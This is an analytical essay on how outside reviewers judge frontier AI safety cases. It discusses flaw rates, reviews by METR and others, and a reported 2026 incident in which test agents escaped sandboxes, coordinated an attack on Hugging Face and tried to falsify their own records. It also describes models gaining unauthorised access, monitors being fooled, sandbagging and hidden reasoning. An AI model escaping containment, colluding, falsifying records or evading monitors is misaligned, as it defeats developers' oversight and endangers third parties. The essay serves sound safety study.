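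If a safety argument is flawed, the risk can be anything from negligible to very high. When the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider had been running for five years, two researchers found a real gap in the argument that it was safe. Physicists had been reassured by the fact that the Earth has survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be here to notice if it hadn't. The conclusion held after the gap was repaired, with an estimated risk below 1 in a trillion a year. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test reached the wrong conclusion because they left one reaction out of their model. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

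Ord and colleagues also divide the chance that an argument is sound into three factors: that the background theory is adequate, that the model built on it is adequate, and that the calculations are correct. Suppose a reviewer of the invented case is 90% sure that tests predict how the model will behave in training, 90% sure that the developer has listed the important routes to harm, and 99% sure of the arithmetic. Multiplying these fairly generous figures gives about an 80% chance that the argument is sound, and so about a 20% chance of a flaw instead of 1%.

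The record for frontier AI is too short to show that serious flaws in safety cases are rare. By the 3/*n* rule, reviewers would have to see about 300 comparable safety cases without a serious flaw to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% have one. At the same confidence level, 20 cases without a serious flaw would be consistent with a rate as high as 14%.

Reviewers can estimate roughly how many defeaters they have missed by having two teams search independently. Suppose that one team finds 20 defeaters in a case, another finds 15 without seeing the first team's list, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's defeaters, which suggests that it found about half of all the defeaters in the case. There would then be about 30 in total, of which the teams have found 25. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate is too low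 if some defeaters are hard for everyone to spot, which is likely for the ones that matter most. For example, both teams would miss a defeater that depends on a scientific fact nobody has discovered yet.

The risk if the argument is flawed is even harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit there is very little to go on. A reviewer might start from the risk they would have estimated without reading the case. If the flaw is in the claims about safeguards, this estimate is roughly the inherent risk, but a hazard the case missed could make the risk higher still.

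It may be easier to start from an acceptable level of risk and work backwards. Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the total chance of catastrophe would have to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety report were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they knew of no argument that it was that low.

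The invented case's limit of 1 in 100,000 would require the risk of catastrophe given a flaw in the argument to be below 1 in 1,000 if the chance of a flaw is 1%, and below 1 in 20,000 if it is 20%. The reviewer can then ask the developer why a catastrophe would be that unlikely even if its argument were wrong, because a developer with no answer is relying entirely on having made no mistake.

### The Hugging Face incident

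In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandboxes, the isolated computers meant to contain them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents combined several software flaws that nobody had known about. The monitors OpenAI used on much of its other work weren't running on these tests.

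Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was affected, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its own agents were responsible.

Much of this was foreseeable. Researchers have known for a decade that AI systems cheat to earn higher scores, and sandboxes exist because models might try to get out. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and gaining unauthorized internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know about the message board, so the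 hazard was missing from their analysis even though colleagues had observed it weeks earlier. A hazard log that everyone had to consult might have helped more than another round of testing.

The scale of the cooperation does seem to have been a surprise. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, lists five things she got wrong at the start. She expected a few separate escapes, but about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. She also underestimated how much they communicated, misjudged their goals, and did not expect them to make sacrifices for one another or to try to falsify records of their own actions.

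The incident shows that a sandbox can pass its tests and fail soon afterwards, so it isn't credible that an argument for containment has only a 1 in a million chance of being flawed. The incident doesn't show that such failures are common. People investigated it because it went badly wrong, and nobody has published a count of comparable tests that went as planned. Since no catastrophe followed, it also reveals little about how often an unexpected failure would lead to one.

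Other companies found similar incidents once they looked. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The scan missed a fourth, which staff found in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 1 in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. Neither rate is the chance that a safety case is flawed, because a single misconfiguration would have made a case unsound if it relied on the claim that the models in these tests had no internet access. The larger search also began by looking for signs of internet access, so it was good at finding more incidents of a familiar kind but might have missed a new kind.

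The incidents may also share causes, which would make them weaker evidence of a general problem than the same number of incidents with separate causes. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that the same outside partner had built. Fortune (2026) reported that a model from Meta broke into a real system after an outside testing company mistakenly gave it internet access.

The rate is also unlikely to stay the same as models improve. Cotra writes that six months earlier, the typical publicly known incident involved a single agent that altered a test or looked up the answers. Any estimate of the risk of a mass escape based on those incidents would have been too low. Anthropic considers its own incidents more severe examples of failures it already knew about, but says that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate them" and that there are probably other gaps.

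The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to find out whether the behaviour emerged suddenly and whether the developer's fixes address the root causes. Reviewers currently have to decide without a record of surprises to use in the formula, but they would eventually have one if developers published these answers for minor incidents too.

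### Refusing, or reserving part of the limit

The strictest response is to refuse approval while any defeater remains unresolved. The developer must then answer every recorded doubt, including the inconvenient ones, and the people who know the most about the system have to do the explaining. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outside reviewers applied a version of this rule to a Google DeepMind safety case.

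Hardly any case would pass under this rule. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) drafted a case for RobotCorp, an invented company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write their code. They listed 18 defeaters and left 17 unresolved. One of the 17 concerned their claim to have identified all residual risks. Employees might change how they work as they get used to the agent, in ways nobody can foresee, and Barrett and colleagues concluded that neither more evidence nor better arguments could settle this. A reviewer who applied the rule without exceptions could never approve the agent.

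The rule also gives authors a reason not to write defeaters down, and it does nothing about hazards nobody has recorded. It works better if a separate team searches for defeaters and the reviewer tolerates minor ones, following Bloomfield and Rushby.

A gentler option is to reserve part of the risk limit for unidentified hazards. If the limit is 1 in 100,000, the reviewer might allow 1 in 200,000 for the listed hazards and reserve the other half for unlisted ones. This stops developers from allocating the whole limit to the hazards they identified, but it requires extra work on those hazards, which may already be the smaller part of the risk.

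Nobody can show that the risk from unidentified failure modes fits within the reserve set aside for it. If there is a 1% chance of an unknown flaw, and a 1% risk given that flaw, the unknown risk is 1 in 10,000, which is twenty times the reserve and ten times the entire limit. To fit within the reserve, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 1 in 2,000. A reviewer who sets a reserve without asking for an argument about that figure has only allocated the risk on paper.

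### Layers that fail for different reasons

Some safeguards work against dangers that nobody has listed. If a training cluster has no physical connection to the outside, the model can't escape over the network, whatever software flaws it finds. A filter that looks for known tricks doesn't protect against unknown ones in this way. Reviewers can therefore require several layers of safeguards and check that no single cause would disable them all.

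Arguments can also be layered, so that each matters only if the ones before it fail. Ord and colleagues praise the physicists who assessed the risk from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for giving three such arguments. First, the black holes should evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't, they could threaten the Earth only if they also shed their electric charge quickly, which seems incompatible with known physics. Third, if they did both, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. As with stacked safeguards, layering helps less if one mistake could undermine all the arguments.

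The 2026 incidents revealed several shared causes of failure. The agents at OpenAI used one internal service both to exchange messages and to reach the internet, so supposedly separate sandboxes had a common weak point. Axios reports that the agents could also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model kept reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later ran the transcript past a new monitor that reads models' reasoning, and the monitor accepted the model's mistaken belief and missed the attack, which shows that such monitors can inherit a model's mistakes.

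Separate layers are expensive because they need their own hardware, credentials and staff, and they also slow research down. A reviewer can check only for the shared causes of failure that he or she thinks of, so the original problem remains in a smaller form. One of RobotCorp's open defeaters was that four safeguards would be enough together only if they had no failure mode in common. Still, showing that two systems share no passwords is usually easier than showing that a list of hazards is complete.

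### Small steps with an expiry date

Even when a reviewer can't predict where a long run will lead, they may be able to predict its next week. Barrett and colleagues note that managing risk becomes more like exploration as uncertainty grows, and that before taking a step, decision-makers need to know they could recover from a mistake. The reviewer could approve a short, small run, list in advance the events that would stop it, and let the approval expire after a fixed period. RobotCorp's case covers only three months, and any new version of the AI model needs fresh checks before it may change the company's code again. After the incident, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it carried out smaller ones.

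Scaling up in small steps reduces the risk only if a hidden failure mode causes a minor incident before a catastrophe and staff respond to it. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a hidden failure mode that would be catastrophic at full scale. If it would cause a minor incident first in nine cases out of ten, and staff always stopped in time, small steps would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.1%. If staff acted on only half of the warnings, the risk would fall only to 0.55%. After its staff missed warnings, OpenAI adopted a rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

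Each step takes time and requires another review. An expiry date also achieves little by itself. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, a 60-day approval carries a risk of about 1 in 61,000, but six consecutive approvals bring the total back to nearly 1 in 10,000. Renewals lower the risk only if reviewers learn something between approvals and are willing to refuse the next one.

Small steps offer the least protection against harms that can't be undone or that come without warning. For example, nobody can recall a model's weights once someone has copied them, and a dangerous ability may appear only at full scale or in the middle of an approved period. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would hide its aims until people had already lost control. If they are right, the success of earlier small steps would give no reassurance about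 the last one.

### Evidence that the developer understands the system

The remaining option is to require evidence that the people in charge understand what they are approving. An engineer who understands a system can often work out how it will behave in untested conditions, and will notice sooner when something doesn't fit. Barrett and colleagues worry that safety cases no longer provide this evidence of understanding, because developers write them under time pressure and increasingly with AI, which can produce a coherent document that nobody has thought through.

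In their method, the decision-maker signs a "Personal Understanding Statement" covering the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why this is the right decision to be making. For each of these, the decision-maker must be able to trace the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict the effect of changes, challenge it and revise it. They also list what remains unclear and whether the decision depends on it. Not knowing how a particular test works may be fine if only the result matters. If the decision does depend on something unclear, they must resolve it, justify relying on someone else, or refuse.

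A team of four tried the method on RobotCorp for 12 weeks. They first planned to let the whole company use the agent, but eventually decided to invest in more safeguards and evidence before deploying it even for coding. They also compared their safety case with an official report on the dangers posed by human employees and found hazards they had missed, such as the agent influencing staff or helping a malicious employee reach restricted data. Checking a safety case against another field's list of hazards takes little effort and can reveal some of the failure modes it missed.

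There is little evidence for the method so far. The company was fictional, one of the people assessing the method had invented it, and the team devised tests of understanding but didn't run them on anyone. The method would also be more burdensome in a large company, where a chief executive might rely on a head of research who relies on safety engineers.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody understands frontier models well enough to pass a demanding version of the test. Barrett and colleagues distinguish systems that people can test directly, systems they can test only in part, systems of a known kind that don't exist yet, and unprecedented systems. A halted model falls into the second group, but the model it will become after 60 more days of training doesn't exist yet and may be unprecedented. Barrett and colleagues suggest that discovering that nobody understands a system may itself be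 useful. That discovery would at least be a reason to keep the steps small.

The best evidence of understanding would probably be a record of successful predictions. Before each step, the developer could write down how often it expects the model to try to cheat, what the monitor will catch and which abilities will appear. Ord and colleagues recommend something similar for risk estimates, which reviewers can test against smaller and more common accidents. If a safety case implied one minor escape in a hundred years and two happened in one summer, the developer would learn that the argument was wrong without suffering a catastrophe.

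### Whether reviewers are asking the impossible

Developers can object that no search can prove that nothing is left to find. If reviewers insisted on ruling out unknown failure modes, they would have to stop every training run, however careful, and by the same reasoning every new bridge and medicine. Ord and colleagues considered an extreme version of this objection, in which nobody may drop a pencil because nobody can rule out that dropping it would destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for this to happen, so holding the pencil seems just as likely to end in disaster, and the two risks cancel out.

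The risks don't cancel out in the same way for a frontier training run. A capable model could plausibly cause a catastrophe, and a halted run can't cause one by breaking out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, so we can take them seriously without worrying about every remote possibility. It also points out that we can't wait for precise probabilities before choosing between acting and doing nothing, because doing nothing is also a choice.

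These replies explain why unknown failures deserve attention, but the objection is right that safety cases should not have to rule them out, because a standard that no developer can meet gives none of them a reason to improve. Reviewers can instead compare cases by how well harm would still be prevented if something failed unexpectedly. One way is to suppose that each claim in turn is false and check whether anything else would prevent the harm.

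In the invented case, the monitor and the staff can still stop the run if the isolation fails, and the isolation still holds if the monitor fails. But if the model can do serious harm without leaving the cluster, none of the safeguards would stop it. The whole case therefore depends on the claim that the model can't do this. A case with the same claimed risk that didn't depend on any single claim would be better, and reviewers can judge this without estimating any probabilities. They should also check what happens if two claims are false at once, since at OpenAI the sandbox failed while the monitors weren't running.

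Ranking safety cases has limits, because the best one may still be too dangerous to approve and reviewers will test only the surprises they can imagine. But reviewers can suppose a claim is false without knowing why, so the exercise covers some failures that nobody has thought of. It also leads to a requirement that developers can meet: no single false claim should be enough for a catastrophe. The developer in the hypothetical run could come closer to meeting it by having a separate team inspect all code that leaves the cluster.

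## What external reviewers have done and found

Few people outside the AI companies have tested a real safety case for a frontier model. The most thorough attempts so far are a review of one Google DeepMind case and METR's series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The review of the DeepMind case relied almost entirely on published documents, while METR saw a good deal of private material.

### Google DeepMind's case on scheming

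In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its top-level claim was that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. The safety case argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and "situational awareness", meaning knowledge of what it is and how people are using and watching it. It then cited tests suggesting that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

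*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) describes what six reviewers made of this argument. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months across all six. Google DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with them. The reviewers set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy, to counter the safety case authors' natural bias towards their own conclusion.

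The reviewers first had to work out what the case claimed. It didn't define "severe harm", and Google DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers replied that until society agrees, the developer has to define the term. They defined it themselves as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They also had to guess whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, and who would use it. "Internal deployment" could mean a small research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android, Chrome and Search. They rated the case's criticality as high because the model might be widely used, the harm could be severe, and oversight might fail.

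The first step of the argument relied on the premise that employees under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. The reviewers found little support for this beyond a short paragraph about companies' experience with their staff, and they offered two counter-examples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both disasters happened without any stealth, when someone with privileged access made one bad change that the usual checks didn't catch.

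CrowdStrike is a better counter-example than Knight Capital, whose loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidents, so they don't show how often a deliberate saboteur would succeed. But a saboteur might need to succeed only once, and could pass the change off as a mistake. Google DeepMind could fix the premise by arguing that its checks stop nearly all dangerous changes, but it would then need evidence of how often they do.

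For the second step, the reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if each claim were true than if it were false. They found that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They reached the same verdict on situational awareness. The top-level claim depends on the claims about real use.

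The difference between moderate and weak support can be large. Suppose a reader is 50% confident in a claim. Results five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raise this to 83%, while results 1.5 times as likely raise it only to 60%. The reviewers declined to publish numbers because the tests overlapped and the main dispute was whether the tests resembled real use at all.

They also wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments against relying on the safety case:

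- The evaluations can't establish that the model lacks the two abilities. Google DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The awareness tests were narrow, and the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested.
- The case relies on human oversight without specifying it. A model works faster than an employee and may produce more than anyone can read, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. Overseers also come to trust automated systems too much and grow tired of alerts.
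- Tests of the product aren't enough for a system that could do severe harm. Aviation, nuclear and medical regulators also want assurance about how the organisation developed the product and how it is run.

The reviewers did not assess how confident a reader should be in the top-level claim, because they thought this was worthwhile only for a valid argument whose defeaters had been resolved. This argument still had many unresolved defeaters. Google DeepMind had listed some of them itself and said the case would still hold in the near future, but it had not explained how much risk they left or why that risk was acceptable. The review took four person-months and found serious gaps in the argument, but it did not establish how likely the model was to cause harm.

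Some of those gaps may matter less than they seem. The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment. They also faulted it for breaking the rules of a notation it may not have been meant to follow. They praised it for being unusually explicit about its reasoning, which also gave them more to criticise, and said that the gaps reflected the state of the field.

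The reviewers say that with closer contact, they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early, and asked for the missing information before going further. During a pause, a developer might therefore learn within days that its case is inadequate, even if a reviewer needs months to approve a good one.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports have a top-level claim, smaller claims and evidence, like a safety case, though they aren't labelled as safety cases. For each important claim, METR rated how clearly Anthropic presented its information and how well Anthropic's reasoning supported the claim, then said whether METR agreed.

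The first review, in October 2025, covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR received the unredacted report, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, and answers to its questions. METR also asked Anthropic to fill in an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its judgment would depend on. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model to make its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) look harmless. A model trained this way may learn to hide bad intentions from anyone who reads its reasoning.

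Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. To check the company's answers, METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen them. It managed to interview one and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much larger the new model's training had been.

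METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might have learned misaligned behaviour so "instinctual" that it never appeared in its written reasoning. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model's abilities were limited. The final version of its review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, down from 6 and 17 in an earlier draft, largely because Anthropic had fixed some of them.

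METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, covered the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", which could cover a wide range of risk levels, but had two major disagreements with the report. One concerned the alignment tests. The model may have recognised that it was being tested, and Anthropic hadn't studied in depth how that affected its behaviour. METR had also seen Opus 4.6 cheat in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. If Anthropic's tests had missed some misbehaviour of this kind, they might also have missed something worse.

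The other disagreement was about the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, which METR did not expect to catch dangerous new abilities reliably. METR wanted predictions that a test could refute, such as a list of long tasks that the model would fail. METR accepted three of the report's four key claims but was "uncertain" about the fourth, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment.

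The same survey was central to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May. In that section, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The survey's crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five of the 16 employees gave answers suggesting it might. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the employees who had given the reassuring answer. Four then changed their minds and the fifth never answered the question directly, yet Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

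Even 16 clear answers would have proved little, because the lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%". An employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously without fully replacing researchers. For example, AI systems might run every experiment while humans only choose the direction.

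METR found the report's evidence inadequate and said that, on this evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion. It ultimately agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

### Evidence from public use

In the March review, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". In both reviews, METR relied partly on evidence that existed only because Anthropic had already released the model.

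An unreleased model has no such record. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and an 80% chance that such a flaw would cause a visible incident within two months of release. Two months without an incident would lower the probability of a flaw to about 2%. If the model has not been released, the probability stays at 10%. To lower it as much, the developer needs other evidence that is just as strong, such as a test that a flawed model would pass only one time in five and a sound model would always pass.

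METR gave limited weight to the record of earlier models. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 to be equally well aligned. METR replied that the changes in scale and training were plausibly too large for the older model's behaviour to give strong assurance. The difficulty is greater for a halted training run, because the finished model will differ even from the one reviewers can test.

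A developer can also build a record by letting its own staff use the model under close monitoring. METR recommended that Anthropic extend monitoring of its coding tool, Claude Code, from 10% coverage to nearly 100%. A record from internal use would cover fewer people and fewer kinds of task than public use, but the developer would have a better chance of seeing what went wrong.

A clean public record may be weaker evidence than it seems. If the flaw in the example would cause a visible incident in only two cases out of ten, perhaps because the model is good at hiding it, two months without one would lower the flaw's probability only from 10% to about 8%. Incidents can also go unnoticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates one of the company's four break-ins to January 2026 and attributes it to an early version of Opus 4.6. Staff found it only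 in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, so METR had written both of its spring reviews without knowing about it. The break-in happened during a test, so METR's statement about public use was still accurate, but nobody had noticed the incident in the developer's own records for seven months.

None of this is a good argument for releasing a model to collect evidence, because the first visible incident could be the catastrophe the safety case was meant to prevent.

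### Reviews of whole companies and single questions

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered four companies instead of one model. METR found that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but didn't have the means to make it highly robust. According to METR's summary, the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this reassurance to weaken within months as models improved.

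A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic and played the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's chain of thought, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. This safeguard therefore depends on models continuing to write down their reasoning. METR found that the best models of the time still needed to do this for hard tasks.

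The companies had no right to approve the report, an improvement on METR's earlier agreements, but they kept other kinds of influence. Any company could withdraw silently before METR published that company's private information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. It also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

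Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed a much narrower question. OpenAI had found that in some of its training, the AI systems that graded its models could see the models' chains of thought. After investigating, it concluded that this was unlikely to have made the models' reasoning substantially less reliable for monitoring them. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed. The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra worry the mistake had caused.

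The remaining worry was about rare behaviour. The grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes of one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model wrote that it wanted power in 0.1% of those episodes, and the grader marked it down only then, this would affect 1.5 in every 100,000 training episodes, too few to show up in OpenAI's measurements. But the training was so large that the model might still have learned to stop mentioning such aims. The reviewer gave roughly a 3% chance that the model had learned to suppress something of this kind.

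The reviewer's verdict on the analysis depended on what readers assumed about information they didn't have. The reviewer found the analysis very reasonable if the missing facts favoured OpenAI, somewhat weaker if readers considered only what OpenAI had published, and "absolutely not convincing" if they assumed that OpenAI had chosen its evidence to persuade them. One missing fact was how much computing power OpenAI had used for this training, which is commercially sensitive. OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing. Verdicts on safety cases with confidential parts would be more useful if reviewers gave a separate judgement for each assumption, because readers could see how much the verdict depends on trusting the developer.

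### Reviews since August 2026

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has led to two published reviews, whose reviewers had very different levels of access. METR wrote one of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), using only the company's internal version of the report, and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

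METR's review of the section on automated research was published on November 5 and was part of a much deeper investigation with extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but expressed doubt about the early warning threshold. Both judgments concerned the models that Anthropic had on July 15, nearly four months earlier. A warning threshold is meant to give a developer time to prepare, and much of that time may have passed before anyone outside the company could publicly question whether the models had crossed it.

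Greater access also led METR to rely more on confidential evidence, which made its conclusions harder for outsiders to check. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up its rivals. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. In March, by contrast, Anthropic had redacted five passages from its own report, and METR said that the redacted information had little influence on METR's conclusions.

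METR has also begun to test OpenAI's safeguards from the inside. METR's *Updates* lists an exercise, published on October 22, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Such evidence would bear directly on a decision to resume training because it shows how a safeguard fails rather than how convincingly someone has described it.

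### The time and access a review needs

OpenAI's September 2026 pause lasted about 11 days. Most of the external reviews took much longer:

| Review | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's scheming case | Three months, part-time |
| METR on Anthropic, October 2025 | 69 days |
| METR on Anthropic, March 2026 | 21 days |
| METR on Anthropic, May 2026 | 52 days |
| Attack on OpenAI's monitors | Three weeks |
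| Redwood Research on OpenAI's analysis | About a week |

The times for METR's three reviews of Anthropic are measured from the day METR received the material to the day it finished its text. Anthropic's checks before publication added at least a week to each of the two 2026 reviews. Even the fastest review took nearly twice as long as the pause, and METR needed two weeks just to send Anthropic a first draft.

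More staff could shorten some of this. The six DeepMind reviewers each worked about 13 days, or about 78 days in total. Ten people working full-time could fit the same work into an 11-day pause with eight working days. But they would still have to wait for the developer's answers, and some of the most useful findings came from follow-up questions about the first answers. For example, METR learned about the pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought only because it asked a second time.

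Redwood Research was quick because it had one question, a draft to respond to and staff at OpenAI who were ready to answer. A developer could prepare for a pause in the same way, by giving reviewers standing access and letting them study the training cluster, the monitors and the shutdown procedure in advance. During the pause, the reviewers would then only have to examine what had gone wrong and what had changed. This would save time only if the safeguards stayed much the same, and after a serious failure the developer may have to rebuild the parts the reviewers already know.

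A fast review may also have to be narrow. METR's May review of Anthropic's report left out the two sections on chemical and biological weapons, in part because METR lacks the expertise. METR (2025) gave OpenAI 17 recommendations on how to test a model whose weights anyone would be able to download, but didn't judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. A developer that cites such work as outside approval overstates what the reviewers concluded.

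### How much agreement is worth

METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict in all four reviews whose conclusions appear above. How much this should reassure anyone depends on how often METR would have agreed if the verdict had been wrong.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is much more dangerous than its developer believes, and that a reviewer endorses 95% of the developer's correct verdicts. If the reviewer also endorses half of the wrong ones, an endorsement lowers that chance to about 5.5%. If the reviewer endorses 90% of the wrong ones, the chance falls only to about 9.5%. METR's four endorsements in a row don't show which kind of reviewer it is, because either kind would probably have given them if all the models were safe.

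Developers were probably right about the risk from the models reviewed so far. In the October 2025 review, METR relied on Opus 4's limited abilities, and the Redwood reviewer wrote that models weren't yet capable enough for their misalignment to pose a catastrophic risk directly. Reviewers have therefore worked on cases where the developer would have been right even with a poor argument. This gives little evidence of how well they would review a model that could cause a catastrophe, which is the kind a developer would have reason to pause.

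Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI, and METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text.

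These are good reasons to discount METR's agreement, but its disagreements are harder to dismiss. METR published its finding that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate even though Anthropic still had the power to veto the review. A reviewer who wanted only to please the company is unlikely to have done so. The flaws METR reports are also stronger evidence than its overall verdicts, because its ties to the companies give it a motive to omit flaws but not to invent them.

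The most critical of these reviews also had the least access. That may be because the DeepMind reviewers had no relationship to protect, or because they couldn't get answers that would have settled their doubts. METR's experience supports both explanations. Private answers from Anthropic led it to drop or downgrade several objections, and it admits that good relations with companies affected what it published about them. A developer could help distinguish between these explanations by giving the same access to a second team that it hadn't chosen and that didn't depend on it for future work.

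A reviewer can also agree with a developer's conclusion without thinking that the safety case establishes it. In May, METR thought Anthropic was right about the risk but hadn't shown it. The DeepMind reviewers thought Google DeepMind hadn't shown its conclusion either, and they didn't say whether it was true. For a model already in public use, a reviewer can accept a weak case because other evidence fills the gaps. A halted training run provides much less of that evidence, so the reviewer should ask whether the case itself establishes the conclusion. By that standard, neither Google DeepMind's case nor Anthropic's section on automated research would have passed.

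## Whether rivals' progress should lower the bar

A developer whose safety case falls short may still want to resume, because its rivals haven't stopped. People disagree about whether this is a good reason.

On the absolute view, the limit on risk is the same whatever other companies do. A developer that can't show it has met the limit should stay paused, even if a less careful company will then build the same kind of model. On the relative view, the decision depends on whether resuming makes a catastrophe more or less likely overall, given what rivals will build. A careful developer could then resume at a risk far above what aviation or nuclear regulators would accept, if staying paused would be worse.

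The relative view is appealing because a limit on one company's risk doesn't protect anyone from the risks another company takes. If the limit is 1 in 100,000 and the leading developer can't get its own risk below 1%, it must stay paused while its rivals overtake it, and everyone then faces whatever risk those rivals are willing to take.

Defenders of the absolute view can reply that every developer can make this argument at once. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies allowed for their competitors' expected systems, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. The argument also faces a moral objection. At a 2% risk of extinction, a developer imposes 160 million expected deaths on people who never agreed to it, and "someone else would have done it" is rarely a good excuse.

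### A break-even example

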